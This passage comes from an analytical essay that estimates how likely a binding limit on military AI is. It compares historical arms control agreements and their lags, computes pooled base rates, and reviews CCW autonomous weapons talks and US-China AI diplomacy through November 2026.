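The nuclear test ban alone is consistent with a ten-year chance of agreement anywhere between 1.5 and 88 per cent. Narrowing that range requires looking at other weapons and other rivals, and deciding whether nuclear weapons resemble military AI closely enough to stay in the reference class.

### The objection to the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn begin by arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. The most important use of nuclear technology, by contrast, is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

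They also argue that AI has no ingredient that a few states can withhold. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, but smugglers have taken some to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of older chips. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance. In this respect, Horowitz and Kahn group AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns, combustion engines and electricity.

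They mainly object to the idea of stopping AI from spreading with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that objection is strong. It is weaker against using past treaties to estimate how long rivals take to limit each other, because a treaty between states that already have a weapon does not depend on a scarce ingredient. States can also limit a weapon whose value grows gradually, as the naval powers did when they put ceilings on their aircraft carriers in 1922.

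Breadth matters more, because it affects what an agreement could cover. In the appendix to their study of dual-use technology, Vaynman and Volpe leave semiconductors, combustion engines and electricity out of their list of weapons, and note that governments have never limited such technologies by treaty or even seriously considered it. Governments have, however, limited what armed forces build from them. European powers signed agreements on bullets, gas, air attack, submarines and warships in 1868, 1899, 1907, 1922, 1930 and 1936. According to Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, none of these agreements tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the engine. There are therefore many precedents for a treaty on one kind of AI weapon, but almost none for a treaty on military AI in general.

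In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. These uses include borrowing concepts such as deterrence, drawing warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and pointing out that governments once seriously considered radical proposals. Differences can also be instructive. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software, which has led some researchers to propose tracking chips instead.

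Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample leans towards people who found the comparison useful. Her defence also supports drawing lessons from nuclear history better than it supports drawing base rates, because a lesson can apply to very different technologies, while a base rate applies only if the cases are similar in whatever determines the rate. That is a reason to keep nuclear weapons in the reference class as one case among several.

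### Seven weapons that came under agreement

The table below lists the first lasting agreement that put legal limits on the leading military powers for each of seven weapons. It also shows the lag in whole years, counted both from when the weapon appeared and from when governments first formally discussed or proposed limits on it.

| Weapon and year it appeared | Talks began | First binding limit | What it restricts | Lag from weapon | Lag from talks |
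|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern battleships, 1906 | 1921 | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number and size | 16 | 1 |
| Poison gas, 1915 | 1921 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 (ban on possession, 1993) | Use in war | 10 | 4 |
| Landmines, 1939 | 1974 | CCW mines protocol, 1980 (ban without the leading powers, 1997) | Use in war | 41 | 6 |
| Biological weapons, 1940 | 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Possession | 32 | 4 |
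| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 1946 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Testing | 18 | 17 |
| Weapons in space, 1957 | 1958 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 10 | 9 |
| Blinding lasers, 1982 | 1986 | CCW laser protocol, 1995 | Use in war | 13 | 9 |

The median time from a weapon's appearance to an agreement is 16 years, so the nuclear lag of 18 years looks ordinary. But the median is only six years when counted from the start of talks, and by that measure the nuclear case is the slowest of the seven.

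Several of these dates are disputable. The count for battleships starts with HMS *Dreadnought*, a British ship that made older battleships obsolete, and leaves out failed naval talks between Britain and Germany before the First World War. The year for landmines marks the start of the first war in which armies laid them in vast numbers. The year for lasers is the year of the Falklands War, when British warships carried lasers meant to dazzle pilots.

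Gas is the most awkward case, because governments had restricted it before anyone used it on a large scale. The 1899 agreement covered only gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre call technically allowable. The ten-year lag between Ypres and the Geneva Protocol is therefore the time governments took to replace a rule that had failed. Even then, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if another country broke it, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Governments did not agree to ban possession of chemical weapons, with inspections, until 1993, 78 years after Ypres.

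The Geneva Protocol also prohibited germ warfare, fifteen years before Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague. The table counts the 1972 convention, which banned possession, because the major biological weapons programmes grew up despite the protocol. The convention has no inspectors, and it did not end every programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. A forecast that states will sign an agreement therefore does not imply that they will keep it.

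### Treaties that the leading powers stayed out of

The best-known weapons bans of the past thirty years do not bind the United States, Russia or China. Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines in October 1996, and they signed it fourteen months later. In February 2007, Norway began a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and that treaty opened for signature in December 2008.

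The talks on cluster munitions went quickly partly because of how the organisers ran them. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) name four ways the talks differed from those under the CCW. States committed to the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no single country could block a text, and included campaign groups alongside governments. They recommend the same method for autonomous weapons and expect the resulting standards to spread to countries that do not join.

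The 1997 and 2008 treaties were also quick in good part because the states most likely to object were absent, and it is unclear how far the standards spread. Wan and colleagues argue that, because of the cluster munitions treaty, using the weapon damages the user's reputation, but they note that Russia and Ukraine have both used it openly. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban, because they wanted mines for defence against Russia, which had never joined.

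The leading powers did accept weaker rules on mines. The 1980 protocol and a stricter 1996 version restrict where and how armies may lay mines, and the United States, Russia and China are parties to both. The table therefore counts landmines as a success in 1980.

### What the CCW has produced

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 as a framework to which they could attach protocols on particular weapons. It began with three, covering mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays. Members added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened the mine rules in May 1996. In 2001 they extended the convention to civil wars.

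The CCW last restricted a weapon in May 1996. In November 2003 its members adopted a fifth protocol, on the unexploded shells and bombs that wars leave behind. The United States, Russia and China have all joined this protocol, which is legally binding and has been in force since 2006. It requires the parties to record what they fire and to clear it or help clear it after the fighting, but leaves them free to use the same munitions. Press claims that the CCW has made no new law in 30 years are therefore true only of limits on weapons.

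CCW members reached agreement on three of the five main subjects they negotiated between 1994 and 2011: lasers, stricter mine rules and unexploded munitions. They failed to agree on mines aimed at vehicles in 2006 and on cluster munitions in 2011. Each agreement took less than two and a half years from when government experts began preparing a text. Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted thirteen years, far longer than any CCW negotiation that succeeded.

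The laser ban is the closest precedent in form, because it restricted a new technology before armies depended on it. It prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and target markers. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the drafters did not define prohibited lasers by their power or other technical features, which new designs might soon have made obsolete. The ban has held so far, but a rule based on purpose is harder to apply to AI, since the same software can often serve both a permitted and a prohibited purpose.

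### The unfinished cases

A table of successes leaves out every weapon that governments tried and failed to limit. The next table adds five such cases and shows how many years had passed for each by 2026.

| Subject and year it appeared | Talks began | Position in 2026 | Years from start of weapon | Years from start of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions, 1943 | 2007 | Treaty without the leading powers | 83 | 19 |
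| All nuclear tests, 1945 | 1955 | Treaty signed in 1996, not in force | 81 | 71 |
| Production of bomb material, 1945 | 1993 | No treaty | 81 | 33 |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1959 | 1978 | No treaty | 67 | 48 |
| Cyber operations, 1998 | 1998 | Voluntary norms only | 28 | 28 |

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty comes closest to success. It can take effect only when 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. All three have signed it, and none is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1996. A forecaster who cares more about behaviour than legal force might therefore count it as a success.

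In the 1950s, the Western powers asked for an end to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, but the table counts from 1993, when the UN General Assembly called for a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, was supposed to negotiate the treaty but has never done so. Several nuclear powers have stopped production voluntarily.

Cyber operations have no clear first appearance, so both clocks start in 1998, when Russia raised the subject at the United Nations. Governments have since agreed there on norms of responsible behaviour, but these have no legal force.

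### How rare agreements are, and which weapons get them

Researchers who count arms control agreements get different totals. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman finds about 225 since 1713, which makes them slightly more frequent than wars between states. Wan and colleagues used a database of 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Vaynman's total includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

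Coe and Vaynman call arms control rare compared with arming, although 225 agreements in three centuries is about two every three years. They studied the disputes over Iraq's weapons, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. These three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and in all three, attempts at agreement failed because of the need for monitoring.

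None of these totals gives a forecaster a base rate, because none includes failed attempts. The dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* might help. It covers every agreement proposed since 1945 and gives the dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far.

Lamberth and Scharre have also studied which weapons come under agreement. They weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability that people expect from it. They also consider whether restraint is feasible, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it and check on each other, and how few countries need to take part. Governments have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more terrible, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control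 works best for weapons that are not especially valuable.

That conclusion fits most of the table, but it is hard to use for forecasting. Armies often learn a new weapon's value only by fighting with it, and a weapon that governments have given up tends to look less valuable afterwards. Battleships are an exception, because they were the main measure of naval power in 1922.

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments could agree to limit battleships because the ships were easy to watch. Shipyards built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count ships or measure their guns. The same governments failed to limit their armies and air forces, which they could expand quickly from reserves of trained men and civilian factories. Checking compliance with those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain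 resisted partly for fear of exposing how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance, because nobody can see them from outside or easily tell them from civilian tools.

Vaynman and Volpe's work helps explain why space appears in both tables. In the 1960s only governments had satellites, each with a specialised job, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967 without arranging to inspect satellites. By the late 1970s satellites had many military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, and the United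 States refused. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Satellite technology had become harder to control as it spread, which is a discouraging precedent for AI.

AI compares badly with past successes on other measures too. On most of eight dimensions, Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rates the prospects for controlling AI as less favourable than those for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons where control succeeded. These ratings are one author's judgement, and they don't show whether AI looks any better than the cases where control failed, which a forecaster needs to know.

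### Estimating a pooled rate

The simplest way to combine the cases is to divide the number of agreements by the number of years during which an agreement could have happened. Statisticians call those years exposure. A success adds exposure until the year of its agreement, and an unfinished case adds exposure until now. If the hazard rate λ is constant and the same for every weapon, the best estimate is

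λ = agreements ÷ total years of exposure

The ten-year chance is again 1 − e^(−10λ).

The seven successful cases took a combined 140 years to reach agreement, counting from when each weapon appeared. That is a rate of 5 per cent a year, which gives a 39 per cent chance of agreement within ten years. The five unfinished cases add another 340 years and no agreements, which cuts the rate to 1.5 per cent a year and the ten-year chance to 14 per cent. The table also gives the results measured from the start of talks.

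| Clock and cases | Agreements | Years of exposure | Rate per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the weapon, successes only | 7 | 140 | 5.0% | 39% |
| From the weapon, all twelve cases | 7 | 480 | 1.5% | 14% |
| From talks, successes only | 7 | 50 | 14.0% | 75% |
| From talks, all twelve cases | 7 | 249 | 2.8% | 25% |

Counting only successes makes agreement look about three times as likely, whichever of the two ways the time is measured. It is like estimating how long people look for work by asking only people who found a job.

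Counting from the start of talks suits military AI better, because governments are already discussing limits on it. Many of the 480 years in the other count passed without anyone proposing limits. Cluster munitions, for example, were in use for decades before governments seriously discussed banning them.

With only seven agreements, the margin of error is still wide. By the same standard used for the test ban alone, the range is about 11 to 44 per cent measured from the start of talks, and 6 to 26 per cent measured from the arrival of the weapon. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the cases are not independent. Three of the twelve concern nuclear weapons, and many of the same governments are involved throughout.

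The estimate also depends on which cases are included. Lamberth and Scharre mention other agreements that governments reached before a weapon was in wide use, such as the bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed and on using the environment as a weapon. Adding two more successes that each took five years from the start of talks raises the chance of agreement within ten years from 25 to 29 per cent. Adding two more unfinished cases of thirty years each instead lowers it to 20 per cent. The list probably omits more failures than treaties, because treaties leave a written record, so the true figure is more likely to be below 25 per cent than above it.

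The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend. Six of the seven successes came within nine years of the first talks, and all five unfinished cases have lasted at least nineteen years. We can see the difference by splitting the 249 years at the thirteenth year of talks, which the CCW has now reached on autonomous weapons.

| Period | Agreements | Years of exposure | Rate per year | Chance within ten years |
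|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thirteen years of talks | 6 | 111 | 5.4% | 42% |
| After thirteen years of talks | 1 | 138 | 0.7% | 7% |

The nuclear test ban is the only late success. A single agreement is weak evidence, and by the same standard, the chance of agreement within ten years after thirteen years of talks could be as high as a third. But it makes sense that the rate of agreement falls over time. Governments settle the easier subjects first, so a subject still open after thirteen years is more likely to be a hard one. The rate would fall for this reason even if delay itself did not make agreement harder.

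Among all twelve cases, thirteen years without a treaty is a bad sign, especially for limits on autonomous weapons. A forecaster who had only the nuclear case might have expected a treaty on these weapons soon, since the nuclear talks succeeded in their seventeenth year. Governments began discussing other military uses of AI, such as its role in nuclear command, more recently, so the higher rate of agreement in the early years of talks may still apply to them.

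## How far military AI diplomacy has come since 2013

By December 2026 the members of the CCW had discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without accepting a limit on them. Meanwhile, governments signed voluntary declarations on military AI outside the CCW, and in 2024 the United States and China began to deal with each other directly on the subject. Some of these steps have counterparts in nuclear diplomacy, so forecasters can compare how quickly each has progressed.

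### The first ten years in Geneva

After the experts' meeting they arranged in 2013, the CCW's members held two more. In December 2016 they replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles from its work. According to one principle, humans must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles have no legal force and don't name any weapon that a state may not build or use. At a review conference in December 2021, the members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

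In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes his deadline as one for starting negotiations, which is easier to meet, but governments neither started negotiations nor concluded an instrument in time.

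That November the CCW's members gave their experts until the end of 2026 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". In diplomacy, an instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, and the members explicitly left open which this one would be.

### Voluntary declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (RealClearWire, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for a "SALT for the algorithm age", reports that 35 states signed a declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February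 2026, and that both the United States and China refused. The two leading powers have therefore moved away from the REAIM texts, even though none of the texts would have bound them.

The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it accept that they should use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", review new systems for legality and test them properly. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version asked states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States dropped that sentence from the final text of November 2023, but it reappeared in the Seoul blueprint, which China declined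 to endorse.

### The CCW decision of 21 November 2026

Most CCW members wanted to start negotiating a treaty when the experts' allotted time ended. On 22 October 2026, fifty states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. They wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama took a similar proposal to the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

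CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had already reported their opposition from the experts' last session in September.

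Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The same summary puts China among the states willing to have a new protocol. China may have to give up little under one, because in 2018 it told the CCW that it would define unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including one that few armed forces would want, which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

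The position of some European governments is less clear. France and Germany joined the October call for a negotiating mandate, but Bot Mutiny's November summary lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as resisting a new law and preferring a nonbinding agreement. France and Germany may have wanted to negotiate without committing themselves to the result.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft mandate through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and the outcome it describes matches the news agencies' reports.

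| When | What the draft asked experts or states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", with "consider and formulate" as an alternative |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions |

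The experts' task under the adopted text is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The mandate does go further than the 2023 one, because the experts now have to draft a whole instrument and not only elements of one. But that change took three years. Løvold stresses that Russia and the United States can each still veto any move towards binding rules.

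The vagueness does not rule out a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's members asked for "an instrument" on unexploded munitions without specifying whether it would be legally binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But that mandate did include the word "negotiate", and the protocol did not restrict any weapons.

A protocol on autonomous weapons would also take time to bind anyone. The experts finish in 2028, and a CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. It binds only the states that accept it, so a government can allow its adoption in Geneva and still decline to join. This process is therefore very unlikely to produce a binding limit that includes the United States, Russia and China before 2029.

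### From Lima to the "super intelligence" dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a meeting in Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The Lima statement is narrower than the sentence China had declined to endorse in Seoul two months earlier. It covers only the decision to launch, whereas the Seoul text also covered actions that inform that decision. If an AI system analysed radar data with no human involved and wrongly told a president that missiles were on the way, its use would violate the Seoul text but not the Lima statement.

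The next steps came in September 2026, through officials who mostly handled trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's visit to Washington, and the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges on AI as candid and constructive and says they were part of consultations on the economy and trade.

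Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the Washington summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. But late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

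China's State Council published almost the same two sentences the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The main difference is that the Chinese version uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI", which is odd because the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference probably doesn't matter for the channel, but it suggests that the governments had not signed a common text.

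The announcements left most of the design open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the dialogue had begun.

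### Lonergan on the September steps

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan proposes judging these steps as confidence-building measures, since they are not arms control. She argues that a dialogue and a channel would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and that they come without enforcement or verification.

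Bessent's explanation supports her. He said the aim was more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Lonergan thinks such steps are possible because both governments worry about what AI could do in a crisis, especially near decisions about nuclear weapons, even as they compete hard for its military advantages. As early as 2021, a Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

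Her conclusion is right, but the lack of verification is the weaker of her two reasons. The stronger one is that the September steps prohibit nothing. The bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in orbit also lacked inspectors, yet both are arms control because they prohibit something.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Lonergan wrote two weeks before Trump and Xi met again, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November. The understanding reported from that meeting is closer to a limit, because it concerns how armed forces may use AI.

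Almost everything known about the understanding comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that both sides agreed not to launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

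These versions differ greatly in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, but a rule about launching major operations would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets. Bessent did not say what counts as major or as involvement.

The Chinese account is thinner and doesn't mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi had used nearly the same words about human control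 in September, so Beijing's published position had not visibly changed.

American diplomats were also more cautious than Bessent. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, they said in Geneva that week that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

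The leaders may have reached an oral understanding that China prefers not to publicise, or Bessent may have reported a general remark about human control as a more specific promise. A forecaster should record Shenzhen as a reported understanding until both governments publish a text.

If the understanding requires only that a human launch the operation, most of the weapons under discussion in Geneva would remain legal. This narrow reading would at least explain how the United States could agree to the understanding on Thursday and resist a treaty mandate in Geneva on Friday.

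### The AI steps beside the nuclear ones

The table starts the nuclear clock at Baruch's speech in June 1946 and the AI clock at the CCW mandate of November 2013.

| AI step | Years from start | Nearest nuclear step | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | 11.0 | Joint statement on nuclear war, November 1985 | 39.4 |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | 12.9 | Hotline, June 1963 | 17.0 |
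| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | 13.0 | Testing moratorium, November 1958 | 12.4 |
| CCW mandate to "elaborate", November 2026 | 13.0 | Opening of the test-ban conference, October 1958 | 12.4 |
| No binding partial measure yet | – | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 17.1 |
| No binding cap on central weapons yet | – | SALT I, May 1972 | 25.9 |

On this timeline, December 2026 for military AI corresponds to about mid-1959 for nuclear weapons. Compared with nuclear diplomacy at that point, military AI diplomacy is well ahead on statements of principle, about four years ahead on emergency communication, and roughly level on talks, though each of these comparisons is loose.

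In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Lima statement, like theirs, is a single sentence of principle that limits no weapons. But Reagan and Gorbachev were addressing the main danger between their countries, while Biden and Xi addressed only one extreme use of military AI, which neither government was known to want.

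The hotline is a better match for the incident channel, although the 1963 agreement was more complete. Its annex specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line opened ten weeks later. The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 is a later precedent, which Lawfare recommends as a model alongside the hotline. It legally bound each superpower to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained event that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. The superpowers took 25.3 years to reach a binding agreement that defined what had to be reported, and Washington and Beijing have not yet reached one.

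The AI channel between Washington and Beijing is at least their third emergency line. According to War on the Rocks, they announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on another between their defence ministries in 2008. The earlier lines have not always helped. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon.

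Like the testing moratorium, the Shenzhen understanding rests on separate statements with different wording. But the moratorium stopped tests the nuclear powers had been conducting regularly, and the world could tell when the Soviet Union resumed them. Nobody has reported that either country cancelled a programme or changed an order because of the understanding, and a foreign government could hardly tell if a human had been left out of a decision.

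A closer precedent is the June 1998 announcement by President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin that they would not aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither country could check the other's promise, and crews could retarget the missiles quickly. In the twenty-eight years since, the United States and China have not agreed on any binding limit on each other's forces.

The nuclear test-ban conference that opened in 1958 had three members, all nuclear powers, and its purpose was to write a treaty. The CCW talks need the consent of 128 members, and their mandate does not include the word "negotiate". A closer nuclear parallel to the CCW talks may be the meeting of technical experts in the summer of 1958, but those experts finished in two months, and their governments then agreed to negotiate.

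### The end of New START

While governments took these first steps on AI, some of the oldest forms of nuclear arms control were ending. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired without a replacement on 5 February 2026, the same week as the REAIM summit in Spain.

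When New START expired, it was the last in a line of caps on strategic arsenals that had begun with SALT I nearly 54 years earlier. The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had ended in 2019. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty finished their review conference without a consensus document, as they had in 2015 and 2022.

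Other Cold War agreements, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, remain in force, and Washington and Moscow still have a hotline. The caps on arsenals took longest to reach and were the ones that lapsed. Unlike a ban on atmospheric tests, they had to be renegotiated as forces changed.

The expiry of New START matters for AI forecasts in two ways. First, a binding limit may be reached by a given date but not last, so the probability that it will still be in force ten years later should be lower. Second, the expiry bears on the great powers' present appetite for binding limits. The leading rivals have not accepted a new one on their own weapons since 2010. A forecaster who uses the rate of agreement from 1963 to 1972, when treaties came every few years, is relying on an unusually favourable period.

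The evidence is less direct for the United States and China, because China never belonged to New START and has refused to join talks on capping arsenals much larger than its own. The two countries are closer to equal in AI, so disparity is a weaker reason for China to refuse talks there.

### Ahead of schedule, or easier to agree

How far military AI diplomacy has come depends first on the starting date. Progress looks very fast if we count from the Hague summit of February 2023 instead of from 2013. By that count, the incident channel took 3.6 years, and military AI is now at the same point in its timeline as nuclear weapons were in early 1950, when the superpowers had agreed on nothing.

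Much of that speed comes from what the two countries chose to agree on. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". That is probably true, and it made the understanding possible, because neither country had to give up a weapon or slow its research. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and in Shenzhen itself Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

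Diplomats also had models to copy. In 2026 they could take for granted that a hotline between enemies is useful, which the negotiators of 1963 had to establish. It is reasonable to expect confidence-building measures for any new technology to arrive sooner than the first ones did. Binding limits may not speed up by the same amount, because they still require a government to give up something it wants.

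The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, doubts that the Cold War is a good template for the United States and China. It argues that the superpowers reached their agreements while relations were improving and their forces were in rough balance. This describes the 1972 SALT agreements better than the 1963 test ban. Relations between Trump and Xi improved during 2026, at least in tone, so the first condition may now be closer to being met.

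Easy agreements may still help bring about harder ones. In 1963 the hotline agreement came less than seven weeks before the test ban, and Nye thinks that early nuclear steps encouraged later ones. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were already moving towards the ban, so the two agreements probably had a common cause. Neither of the telephone links set up between Washington and Beijing in 1998 and 2008 led to an arms control agreement between them, so the new channel may not lead to one either.

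The steps taken from 2024 to 2026 should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of the likelihood of further confidence-building measures a good deal, but that of a binding limit only slightly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text defining "major military actions", or a list of incidents that each side must report, would justify a larger change.

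## Nuclear limits that technical change put out of reach

Nuclear weapons changed while governments argued about them. By the time the superpowers were ready to sign anything, some limits that would once have been fairly easy to check had become almost impossible to check. Comparing the two timelines year by year overlooks this, because it assumes that negotiators can still bargain over the same things after thirteen years as at the start.

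Technical change put three nuclear limits out of reach: a full accounting of bomb material, a ban on testing the hydrogen bomb, and a ban on testing missiles with several warheads. Each case supports the claim that fast technical change can defeat slow diplomacy only if there was some chance that governments would have agreed to the limit before it became impractical.

### From two bombs to 31,000

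The US stockpile grew from two atomic bombs at the end of 1945 to a peak of 31,255 nuclear weapons in 1967, according to figures the US government declassified in 2010. About nine-tenths of that growth came before the end of 1963, the year of the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

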